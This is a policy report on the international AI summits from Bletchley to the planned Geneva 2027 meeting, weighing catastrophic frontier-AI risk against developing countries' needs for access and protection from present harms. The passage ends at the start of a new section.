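# Catastrophic AI risk versus access and present needs: developing countries and the agenda of the AI summits

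## The AI summits and the three concerns in dispute

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies and researchers discuss how states should handle artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host in 2027. No summit has produced a treaty. Each has ended with a short declaration or statement that governments may endorse without legal obligation, along with side documents such as charters, shared platforms and company pledges.

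The series began at Bletchley with a narrow subject, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lele and Pradhan (2026), in *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, trace the British initiative to fears that people would misuse the models, for example to develop chemical or biological weapons, or lose control of them. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the working groups dealt with skills, social inclusion, energy use and economic growth. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describe an agenda focused on putting AI to use among people poorly served by earlier technology.

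Critics of the early summits consider this change overdue. They argue that Bletchley and Seoul addressed the worries of rich countries, while poorer countries lacked the technology and had little protection from the harm it was already causing. Others reply that a catastrophe would do the most harm in the states least able to respond. Judging either argument requires knowing who sets a summit's agenda and exactly what the parties disagree about.

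### The series so far

| Place | Date | Host | Official title | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
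| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration, dated 19 February |

The number of governments endorsing the summit texts fell before it rose. Twenty-eight countries, including China and India, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. At Seoul, ten countries, all of them rich, and the EU supported the leaders' declaration, although Lele and Pradhan record that 27 states agreed a separate ministerial statement there. Close to sixty countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. According to Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed it when it was released.

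The next meeting, the Geneva AI Summit, will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

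### How a host sets the agenda

No treaty founded the series, so no rule sets what a summit must discuss. Instead, the host picks the title and themes, sets up the working groups, sends the invitations and leads the drafting of the final text.

The Swiss preparations show the early steps. In June 2026 Katharina Frey, an AI adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, told the Indian news site ThePrint that "we have decided" on the official name, and she linked the choice to Swiss neutrality (ThePrint, *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). In August the Swiss cabinet fixed the theme and the two priorities and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry them out. According to its press release, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026), the main event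 will cost about six million Swiss francs and sponsors' money will not influence the agenda. Outsiders also have a say. At the Swiss government's request, ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss-based group, ran a workshop on the summit's objectives with forty participants from government, business, universities and civil society, and further consultations are to follow.

Earlier hosts used the same freedom to change the agenda. France turned a meeting on safety into an "Action Summit". The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to EU governments, describes the summit's scope as broader than that of the previous two and lists five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India then organised its summit under three *sutras*, or themes (people, planet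 and progress), and seven *chakras*, or working groups. An Indian official or academic led each of the groups that Lele and Pradhan describe in detail, with foreign co-chairs: the Philippines and Rwanda for human capital, Switzerland and Nigeria for inclusion, Brazil and Japan for safe and trusted AI, and France for resilience and energy efficiency. This gave several developing countries a formal post they had not held before in the series, within a structure that India had designed.

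Most of the drafting of a summit declaration happens before the summit opens. For Paris, officials of the EU's member states discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could send written comments. They received the final version on 4 February, six days before the opening. For New Delhi, Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of 10 February that already describes the participants as having "gathered in New Delhi on 19 February 2026" and has the placeholders A, B and C in its list of endorsing countries. Three days later EU governments had the text for endorsement, with its clauses unchanged, attached to Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The official version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens with the same preamble almost word for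 word. A government that wants a clause in a summit text must therefore secure it in the preceding weeks, through officials who read drafts quickly and know whom to call. This puts a ministry with two people working on digital policy at a disadvantage, whatever the summit's theme.

The host has less power over the text than over the programme, because endorsement is voluntary and a refusal embarrasses the host. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence institute RUSI, relays a *Times* report that the United States had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The United States then declined to sign anyway. The British government also declined, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little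 on national security. A host who wants many signatures has good reason to write a text that nobody will refuse to sign. The New Delhi declaration won far more signatures than any earlier summit text, and Swissinfo found no concrete commitments in it.

Governments can also join late. New Zealand endorsed the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the New Delhi declaration within days of that summit, bringing the total to 91 according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By the end of April, Singh and colleagues put the total at 92 or slightly more. A long list of endorsers is weak evidence about who shaped a text, because some of the countries on it joined after the text was finished.

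The host is chosen informally. Switzerland offered in January 2026 to host the 2027 summit, after working with India on the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the press release announcing the offer, left the final decision to the summit in Delhi, where the Swiss president confirmed that Switzerland would host. In effect, the power to set the agenda passes to a government that volunteers, has the money and is acceptable to the others.

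### Catastrophic risk, present harms and access

Three terms recur in the dispute, and people on both sides use them loosely.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm from frontier AI, either because someone deliberately misuses a model or because people lose control of it. The term excludes disasters that frontier AI did not contribute to and small crimes committed with a frontier model.

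*Present harms* are those that AI systems already in use are causing, such as fraud, discrimination, surveillance and wrongful denial of services. These systems need not be advanced, and some are little more than a scoring formula attached to a database.

*Access* is a country's practical ability to obtain, run, adapt and benefit from AI. It includes computing power, data, models, skills and language coverage. A country whose citizens can open a chatbot on their phones has some access, but it may still be unable to run a model on its own machines or adapt one that works badly for its people.

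Access and present harms are separate concerns, but people often group them as "the needs of the Global South" and set them against catastrophic risk. *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, which the AI-policy publication Transformer ran shortly before the New Delhi meeting, observes that catastrophic risk is not high on the agenda of most developing countries, which worry more about access. The article cites no survey for this, though the programme India chose is consistent with it. Present harms hardly figure in this contrast between catastrophic risk and access, and are easy to overlook when the argument has only two sides.

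The Paris summit is the best evidence that catastrophic risk and present needs are not simply rivals for discussion time, because both seem to have received little of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onward, and that discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". Investment took up the time instead, with President Macron announcing 109 billion euros of private money for AI in France. This is one man's account, and he wanted the summit to keep to extreme risks, though that gave him no obvious motive to invent a shortage of talk about everyday harm. Lele and Pradhan give a milder account, in which the debates at Paris did take up AI monopolies and consumer protection.

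The complaints about access and about present harms also call for different remedies. People who lack access want more AI, sooner and at a lower price, while people harmed by a deployed system want a check on it, which requires money and time. Suppose a finance ministry in a poor country can afford an automated system for benefit claims only if it does without human review of each refusal. A rule requiring that review protects claimants but may make the system too expensive. Similarly, recordings in a language that AI companies have neglected would let a voice assistant serve people who cannot read, but would also help swindlers imitate those people's relatives.

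A government can both widen access to AI and address its present harms. India has subsidised computing power for its developers and has also proposed rules that would require social media platforms to label AI-generated content. But these are separate policies, and a summit can take up access without addressing present harms.

### Four test cases

Definitions like these look tidy until one applies them. Four examples show where they hold.

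Voice-cloning fraud is a present harm. A criminal copies a man's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech and phones his mother to ask for money. This is deliberate misuse of AI, but misuse alone does not make a risk catastrophic. The loss is one family's savings, and the tool can be far less advanced than frontier models. Thousands of such calls may cost a country a great deal, but the losses build gradually, so police, banks and telephone companies can learn from the early cases, which they could not do with a single overwhelming event.

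A welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts people off is a present harm, however many people it reaches. An official has bought a system with a bad rule or bad data, and people who qualify for food or a pension stop receiving it. Nobody intends harm, and nobody has lost control of a powerful model. Stopping the pensions of a million people would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word, but this report treats the case separately because it needs different remedies. These pensioners need a right of appeal and a person with authority to restore their payments, and testing frontier models before release would provide neither. Access also matters, since a ministry whose staff cannot inspect or adapt the system will take longer to find the fault.

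An AI-assisted attack that closes hospitals is the hardest case to classify. If a gang uses an ordinary model to polish its emails and then locks the files of one clinic, the case belongs with fraud, among present harms. If a frontier model finds weaknesses that the attackers could not have found themselves, and hospitals across a country shut for weeks, the attack meets both conditions for catastrophe. The difference is one of degree, and it depends partly on the victim, not only on the model. A health service with spare systems, paper procedures and specialists on call may reopen two days after an attack that would close a poorer one for a month. The case also doesn't fit the usual division of these concerns into "present" and "future", because an attack of the larger kind would be a present event on the day it happened.

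A farmer whose farm-advice tool does not work in her language is missing a benefit that a farmer who speaks English or Hindi can have. This is a failure of access rather than an injury, and it is widespread. Lele and Pradhan note that AI works well in only a few of the world's more than 7,100 languages, and that models trained on more languages are still unreliable in them and miss regional variation. More data may not be enough to help her, since Singh and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, with who produces written and recorded material in a language and who digitises it. Widening access without adequate testing can turn the failure of access into a present harm, for example if the tool gives her fluent but wrong advice in her language and she loses a crop by following it.

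### Which countries count as developing

"Developing countries" in the plainest sense means states with low or middle incomes, usually as classified by the World Bank according to national income per person. "Global South" is a political name for roughly the same states, which governments apply to themselves and each other as much because of alliances and colonial history as because of income.

The two usages classify some of the countries that matter most at the summits differently. China was still in the World Bank's upper-middle-income group in the July 2025 list, just under the line for high income, and it presents itself as a developing country in international negotiations. It also builds frontier models, which, according to Transformer, only China and the United States are able to do. When China sponsored a United Nations resolution in 2024 on helping poorer states build AI capacity,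 with more than 140 co-sponsors, it was a developing country by income but also a supplier of the technology.

Chile, by contrast, is a high-income country by the World Bank's classification and a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, yet it depends on foreign companies for its most capable AI models, much as its poorer neighbours do. The Gulf monarchies are also high-income, and they can buy computing power on a scale that few governments can match, so their position on access has little in common with that of Rwanda or Bangladesh. Even so, Chile and the Gulf states belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, and the summit that the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028 may well be regarded as a second summit in the Global South.

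The number of developing countries in the Bletchley Declaration's list depends on how the term is defined, so critics and defenders of the summit can each choose a count that suits their case. Ten of the 28 countries had low or middle incomes at the time: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey and Ukraine. Including Chile, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on political grounds raises the count to thirteen, and then excluding China as a frontier power lowers it to twelve.

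Income is the better guide for most purposes here, since a state's ability to buy technology and to cope with a disaster both depend heavily on money. But countries grouped by income still differ. India falls well inside the group, yet it has its own model developers and a government target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, by the end of 2026. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's IndiaAI Mission and helped to organise the New Delhi summit, gave Transformer three goals for the event, including opening up access to computing power, data and algorithms, particularly for the Global South, and presenting India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world". A country that hopes to sell AI services to other developing countries shares some of their interests, but its interests conflict with theirs on price and dependence.

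## The charge that frontier-risk summits served rich countries

On 30 October 2023, two days before the first summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than a hundred organisations, academics and campaigners criticised it in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Three British bodies coordinated the letter: the TUC (a federation of 48 trade unions), the Open Rights Group (which campaigns on digital rights) and Connected by Data (which wants the public to have more say over data and AI). The signatories called the summit "a closed door event", preoccupied with the "remote" existential risks of systems whose makers were now trying to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people felt the harms of AI "in the here and now", citing examples such as dismissal by algorithm, loan decisions based on a postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

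The signatories were defending workers and citizens, and did not mention developing countries. They asked to take part in the discussions rather than for computing power, data or models. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the best-known signatories, including Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. All those listed have their headquarters in Europe or North America, though the international union federations among them also have members in poorer countries.

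To turn that complaint into a charge on behalf of poorer countries, a critic has to add a claim about what those countries needed instead. The whole argument then has four premises:

1. Rich hosts and a few companies set the agenda of the early summits.
2. They chose the risks that they themselves feared.
3. Developing countries had more urgent needs, namely access to AI and relief from present harms.
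4. Attention is limited, so frontier risk displaced those needs.

Few critics make all four claims. The letter's signatories objected to who had set the agenda and which risks were on it, and implied that one subject was crowding out the rest. Indian officials base their argument on the need for access and say little about corporate influence. *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, makes the mildest form of the complaint about rich hosts, that advanced economies had dominated the global discussion, with "understandable emphasis on safety".

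Liz Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, makes the fullest recent version of the charge. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that a small group of countries and companies defines safety by what frontier models can do, which leaves out the harm that ordinary systems do in African countries. But Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate and wants governments to coordinate on them. The claim that these worries displace attention from other problems appears elsewhere, for instance in *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog ahead of the New Delhi summit. It says that existential-risk narratives dominate many international forums, "often overshadowing more immediate and systemic issues".

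### Who set the agenda at Bletchley

The British government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023. Four concerned the safety of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) dates the start of formal talks with other countries and leading AI companies to about the same time. Other governments could comment on the programme, but the host had already chosen its subject.

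The guests from outside government were less varied than the governments. As the previous section noted, ten of the 28 countries had low or middle incomes. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 companies and related bodies at the summit, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Apart from the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, the only one from a developing country in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) appears to be Rise Networks of Nigeria. The government's list also has 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. Outside China, only two of these seem to come from developing countries: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

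Late invitations probably made this worse. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), guests from outside government were invited a month or less before the event. A British visa took three weeks on average at the time, and paying for travel is a persistent problem for participants from developing countries.

Many campaigners from rich countries were not invited either. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called the guest list "far from inclusive" in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank describes most of the civil society groups in town meeting at the British Library because they had no invitation to Bletchley. A few critics did get in, since Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter and also appear on the guest list. The guest list separated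 officials and companies from campaigners at least as much as it separated rich countries from poor ones.

The first day's programme is better evidence of who steered the discussion. The UK government, as host, divided the day into eight roundtables, and its *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) lists their subjects and chairs.

| Roundtable | Subject | Chair |
|---|---|---|
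| 1 | Misuse of frontier AI | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister |
| 2 | Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| 3 | Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister |
| 4 | Integration of frontier AI into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute |
| 5 | What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister |
| 6 | What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
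| 7 | What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment |
| 8 | What scientists should do | Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser |

Yi Zeng was the only session chair from an institution in a low- or middle-income country, and his country, China, builds frontier models. Nobody from an Indian, African or Latin American institution chaired a session.

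The influence of companies is harder to establish, but the best clue is the word "frontier". In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". In September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The article also quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who dismissed the phrase "frontier models" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation.

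The definition in the British introduction to the summit closely follows the companies' wording but adds the word "match", so it covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. This largely answers Strait's criticism, because the best models already on sale now fall within the definition. So the companies seem to have supplied much of the vocabulary, and the government then widened the definition to cover more of their products.

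The discussion did not always suit the companies, either. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that governments should turn voluntary commitments into law, test models during training, and in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer has proved it safe. A company wanting to avoid rules would not have proposed these measures. But participants put them off to later meetings, and in 2023 the companies agreed only to voluntary testing.

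The premise about rich hosts is therefore true of Bletchley and Seoul. Companies also clearly had privileged access. It is unclear whether they changed any decision the British government would otherwise have made, and the letter contains an accusation on this point but no evidence for it.

### Whose fears the host chose

The British government concentrated the summit on misuse and loss of control. It did not deny that AI caused other harm, but wrote that misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes", together with each country's own policies. It was referring to the work of the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy), the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7's Hiroshima process.

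For the British hosts this was a sensible division of labour, since a short meeting of about a hundred people could hardly cover everything and other bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. It looked different to governments outside those bodies. Frank lists the countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and GPAI, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. None of these five belonged to the Council of Europe either. The hosts had thus invited them to discuss the risks of models they did not build, and referred the harms their citizens might already be suffering to forums in which they had no seat. India and Brazil were better placed, since both belonged to GPAI and India was about to chair it.

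This is stronger evidence for the charge than anything in the open letter. It holds even if the British officials who drew up the plan sincerely believed that it covered every risk.

Some harms had no forum. According to a commentary from the London School of Economics, the summit would exclude the damage done in producing AI: Kenyan workers labelled training data for less than two dollars an hour and had to look at disturbing material, electronic devices dumped in the same region release hazardous substances, and lithium mining takes water from indigenous communities in South America. These harms fall on poorer countries while users elsewhere benefit, and no test of a finished model would detect them.

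People in rich countries also objected to the summit's choice of risks. In a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Oliver Marsh, in *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that Britain "did not need to throw its full weight behind the Frontier Risks narrative". It is therefore too simple to say that rich countries chose the risks they feared, since the British government made the choice, with encouragement from some researchers and companies, and others in the rich world objected.

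### What joining the summit meant

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that "every single nation represented at this summit" had signed the first international statement on the nature of frontier AI risks, and he presented the statement as the start of a shared understanding. If India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda shared that understanding, the charge that the summit served only rich countries is much weaker.

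India's minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar gave the clearest support for this reading. He told the plenary session that governments had learned from social media that allowing "innovation to get ahead of regulation" leads to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation, and that he did not want AI to follow the same course. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023), a news-agency report of the speech, adds that he was due to join the roundtable on misuse, which covered biological and cyber attacks. IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal, reports that on the second day he repeated that safety and trust should guide AI and that platforms should be accountable to their users.

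The minister warned against unregulated innovation, so his concern with safety does not seem to have been imposed on him. But he disagreed about what safety included and who should decide. The dangers he described were mostly those of online platforms, and misinformation was among the subjects that the British hosts had assigned to other forums. He also wanted a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the rules for technology.

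The African ministers talked mainly about opportunity. Bosun Tijani of Nigeria told the summit that AI offered "our generation a historical opportunity", the African technology site Condia reported. Others commented in a side announcement, the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). Eliud Owalo of Kenya welcomed a partnership that would ensure developing countries "are not left behind in the AI revolution", and Paula Ingabire of Rwanda wanted African countries to become "producers, not just consumers". Owalo also mentioned preparing for risks, but neither he nor Ingabire referred to losing control of a model.

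These African statements deserve somewhat less weight because they come from a British press release about money for Africa, in which a minister was unlikely to complain about the host's agenda. Brazil endorsed the declaration too, but its endorsement doesn't show what its delegation would have preferred to discuss.

Governments had good reasons to attend whatever they thought of the subject. The declaration had no legal force, and its opening paragraph mentions inclusive growth and sustainable development alongside safety, so a government with other priorities could sign it comfortably. The host also promised that countries at the summit would have representatives on the panel advising a new scientific report on AI risk, so a government that stayed away would have given up a say in the report and gained nothing in return.

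The official record also shows less agreement than Sunak's speech suggested. According to the chair's summary, participants "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Endorsement shows that these governments accepted frontier risk as a proper subject for diplomacy, but not that they would have ranked it first.

A government's actions are better evidence when it can choose for itself, and India soon had the chance. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its IT ministry, told an American audience in December 2025 that the New Delhi organisers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" towards what AI could do for human development. The two-year gap weakens the comparison a little, because by then France had already broadened the summit series and the politics of AI had changed in Washington. But India still chose freely to put "impact"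 in the summit's title.

### Access, present harms and public opinion

Krishnan has also made a demographic case for access. In a speech in September 2025, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2025), he called AI "probably the last opportunity" for the countries of the Global South "to truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old". A country with many workers and few pensioners can save, invest and grow quickly. As its population ages, fewer workers have to support more retired people, and growth becomes harder. In an address on the coming summit, Krishnan described AI as perhaps the last window for lasting prosperity before ageing begins to limit growth. GZERO Media's *India's race to leverage AI by 2047* reports him saying that India must use the technology to become a developed country by 2047.

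If he is right, delay does permanent damage, because a country that waits ten years for safer or cheaper models cannot recover those years of favourable demography. People who worry about catastrophic risk also warn of irreversible harm, since society cannot undo the release of a dangerous model or regain control of one after losing it. Because both sides fear permanent damage, neither can dismiss the other merely as hasty or overcautious.

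The remark is an official's judgement, though, and "probably" is the only estimate in it. In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of his December appearance, Krishnan describes his hopes for diagnostic tools that would help India's limited number of doctors treat more patients, and for teaching aids in schools. He also says India lacks enough computing power, enough data in usable form, and models trained on Indian languages. These obstacles are problems of access in the strict sense, and they support the claim that access was an urgent need. Diagnostic tools and teaching aids are not enough to support the much larger claim that AI will make India rich if it overcomes them.

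Orembo's evidence concerns the other half of the premise, present harms. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how an institution uses it and the society it is used in. A model may pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still harm people once an institution deploys it. Her examples include welfare systems that offer no appeal, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse, and medical translation in languages for which nobody tested the model. She cites a United Nations scientific panel that found machine translations turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

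Orembo and Krishnan describe much the same kind of credit system, but with opposite effects. Krishnan wants banks to apply AI to records of small digital payments, so that a vegetable seller with no credit history can get a loan. Orembo lists credit-scoring systems that quietly shut informal workers out of finance. Whether the seller gains or loses a loan depends on whether her transactions leave a digital record, how the bank treats customers without one, and whether she can challenge a refusal. A summit that gave developing countries everything Krishnan asked for might therefore increase the harm Orembo describes, unless somebody also paid for checks on the lending systems.

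Governments and campaigners in developing countries have sometimes asked for both AI safety and a wider share of AI's benefits, seeking to be included in safety efforts rather than dismissing them as a distraction. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, Orembo reports, a South African delegate demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries, while a Pakistani delegate objected that a few countries and companies were writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated, so is the evidence about its risks. Earlier, youth groups from India, Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere had signed a report by Podar (2025) that asked leaders to deal with the risks facing the Global South and to distribute the benefits of AI more widely.

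None of this shows what ordinary people in poorer countries think, and there is little evidence about that. Gregory Allen of CSIS, interviewing Krishnan, cited an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50 per cent of respondents in the United States and 19 per cent in India were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Krishnan's explanation was that AI threatens office work, which makes up a smaller share of jobs in India than in rich countries, and that Indians see the technology as a chance to catch up.

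The gap of 31 percentage points is large, but Allen gave no sample sizes and compared only two countries. The Indian figure cannot represent Kenya or Brazil. The other 81 per cent of Indians are not necessarily enthusiasts, since a person can be equally worried and excited. The question measures general mood about AI. Respondents did not have to choose between access and protection from catastrophe, which is the choice in dispute at the summits.

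Subject to those limits, a country's position at a summit is a poor guide to what its people fear. The Indian government and public both seem optimistic about AI, but the American government and public seem to disagree. Half of the Americans surveyed were mainly concerned about AI, in a year when their government reportedly demanded that the Paris statement not mention existential risk.

The Indian figure also somewhat weakens the critics' case. If present harms weighed heavily on most Indians, more than a fifth of them would probably be chiefly worried about AI. The harms may be serious but affect only a minority, or people may not connect them with the technology, because a pensioner whose payment stops may never learn that software stopped it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is more consistent with the claim that developing countries want access than with the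 claim that they want relief from harm.

### Whether frontier risk displaced the other subjects

The charge depends on the premise that governments have limited attention. If they can attend to frontier risk without neglecting anything else, a summit on frontier risk takes nothing away from other causes, and the early summits might have done developing countries no disservice even if all the points above are true.

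Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested a version of this charge on the public. Their 2025 PNAS paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them. If existential warnings distract people, those who read them should have worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

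The catastrophic headlines made respondents more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which had worried them more than catastrophe to begin with. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

A smaller study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), found the same order of worries. It tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. It also argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Several of its authors work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. The result makes it hard to believe that talk of extinction has drawn the public's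 attention away from everything else.

Supporters of work on catastrophic risk have drawn a broad lesson from the Zurich experiments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that they refute the common claim of distraction and that one worry about AI usually comes with others. This is a reasonable conclusion about members of the public reading headlines, but applying it to a summit goes well beyond what Hoes and Gilardi measured.

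Survey respondents can say they are very worried about two dangers without choosing between them, but at a summit, time spent on one is taken from the other. A summit lasts two days, each minister can attend only one roundtable at a time, and officials who spend October redrafting a paragraph on model testing do not spend it on welfare systems.

The participants were also British and American, and poorer countries' governments have fewer staff to divide among subjects. The experiments recorded what people said shortly after seeing a few headlines, whereas diplomats allocate their time over months, under instructions from ministers. At Bletchley, the host deliberately left most present harms off the main agenda and explained why in writing, so the agenda would have been narrow even if nobody had been distracted.

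The experiments do bear on summits indirectly. Voters who hear about catastrophic risk still worry about jobs and discrimination, so politicians in Britain and the United States remain under pressure to deal with those problems. That pressure helps Kenyan data workers less, because they do not vote in either country.

A better test is how much attention each subject received at Bletchley. Three of the eight roundtables dealt with dangers from frontier models. One dealt with effects on society, and the British organisers assigned crime, online safety, elections and global inequality to that single session. The other four were about what developers, governments, international bodies and scientists should do, and the wider concerns came up in several of them. The group on national policy called for action on the digital divide, and the group on international cooperation made sharing benefits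 one of its three priorities for the next year.

According to the chair's summary, participants pointed to developing countries with "limited access to the technology stack", which would feel the effects of AI without being able to build it. They also wanted governments to tackle current harms "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. The critics' points were therefore raised at the meeting, but their results varied considerably.

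Frontier risk received lasting arrangements: an international scientific report, an agreement that governments would test new models with the companies' cooperation, and a British institute to do the testing. For access, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million in funding, £38 million of it from Britain, for a programme starting in sub-Saharan Africa. Over five years, the partners intended to train researchers, create or expand at least eight university laboratories, and make AI work better for speakers of 46 African languages. The sum is modest, about a twelfth of the $1.25 billion that Krishnan gives as the budget of India's AI programme. But it was more than a gesture, and the work continued. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* summarises a later session at which the British deputy prime minister described support for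 a public computing cluster at the University of Cape Town.

The Bletchley summit did the least about present harms. Participants expressed concern and pointed to the Council of Europe, the G7 and other bodies already working on them, much as the host had planned. The new British institute was supposed to study bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks, but no government took on a new duty at the summit towards people wrongly refused benefits. The displacement that critics describe is easier to see with present harms than with access.

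Whether concern about frontier AI displaced other issues depends on what would have happened without it. The British government called the summit because it was worried about frontier AI. Otherwise, it would most likely have held no summit, rather than one on data workers or farm advice. On that comparison, the concern about frontier models took nothing from developing countries in November 2023, and the summit provided an occasion to launch the £80 million programme.

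The comparison changes once the summits become a series. After Bletchley, governments had a regular meeting on AI, which some developing countries attended and which usually issued a joint text. Time at that meeting was now worth competing for, and a small ministry could not easily create a rival forum for the subjects it preferred. From Seoul onwards, time spent on one subject was no longer available for others. But time taken from frontier risk would not necessarily have gone to present harms. In Paris, much of the time went to investment instead.

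## The reply that poorer states have most to lose

The criticism of the Bletchley and Seoul summits is about who chose the subject and what they left out. Even if that criticism is right, developing countries may still have benefited from the work on frontier risk. People in a country without an airline are safer when foreign inspectors ground a faulty aircraft that would have flown over them, even if nobody consulted their government.

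Some researchers go further and argue that poorer states have more at stake in this work than the rich states that began it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders, so a country can suffer it without building the models.
2. Poorer states have less response capacity, meaning less ability to detect, contain and recover from a shock.
3. The same event therefore costs them more.
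4. Work that lowers the danger at its source therefore serves them too, even if they had no hand in it.

If all four are true, a summit could serve Kenya's interests while ignoring what Kenyan ministers wanted to discuss.

### Who makes the argument

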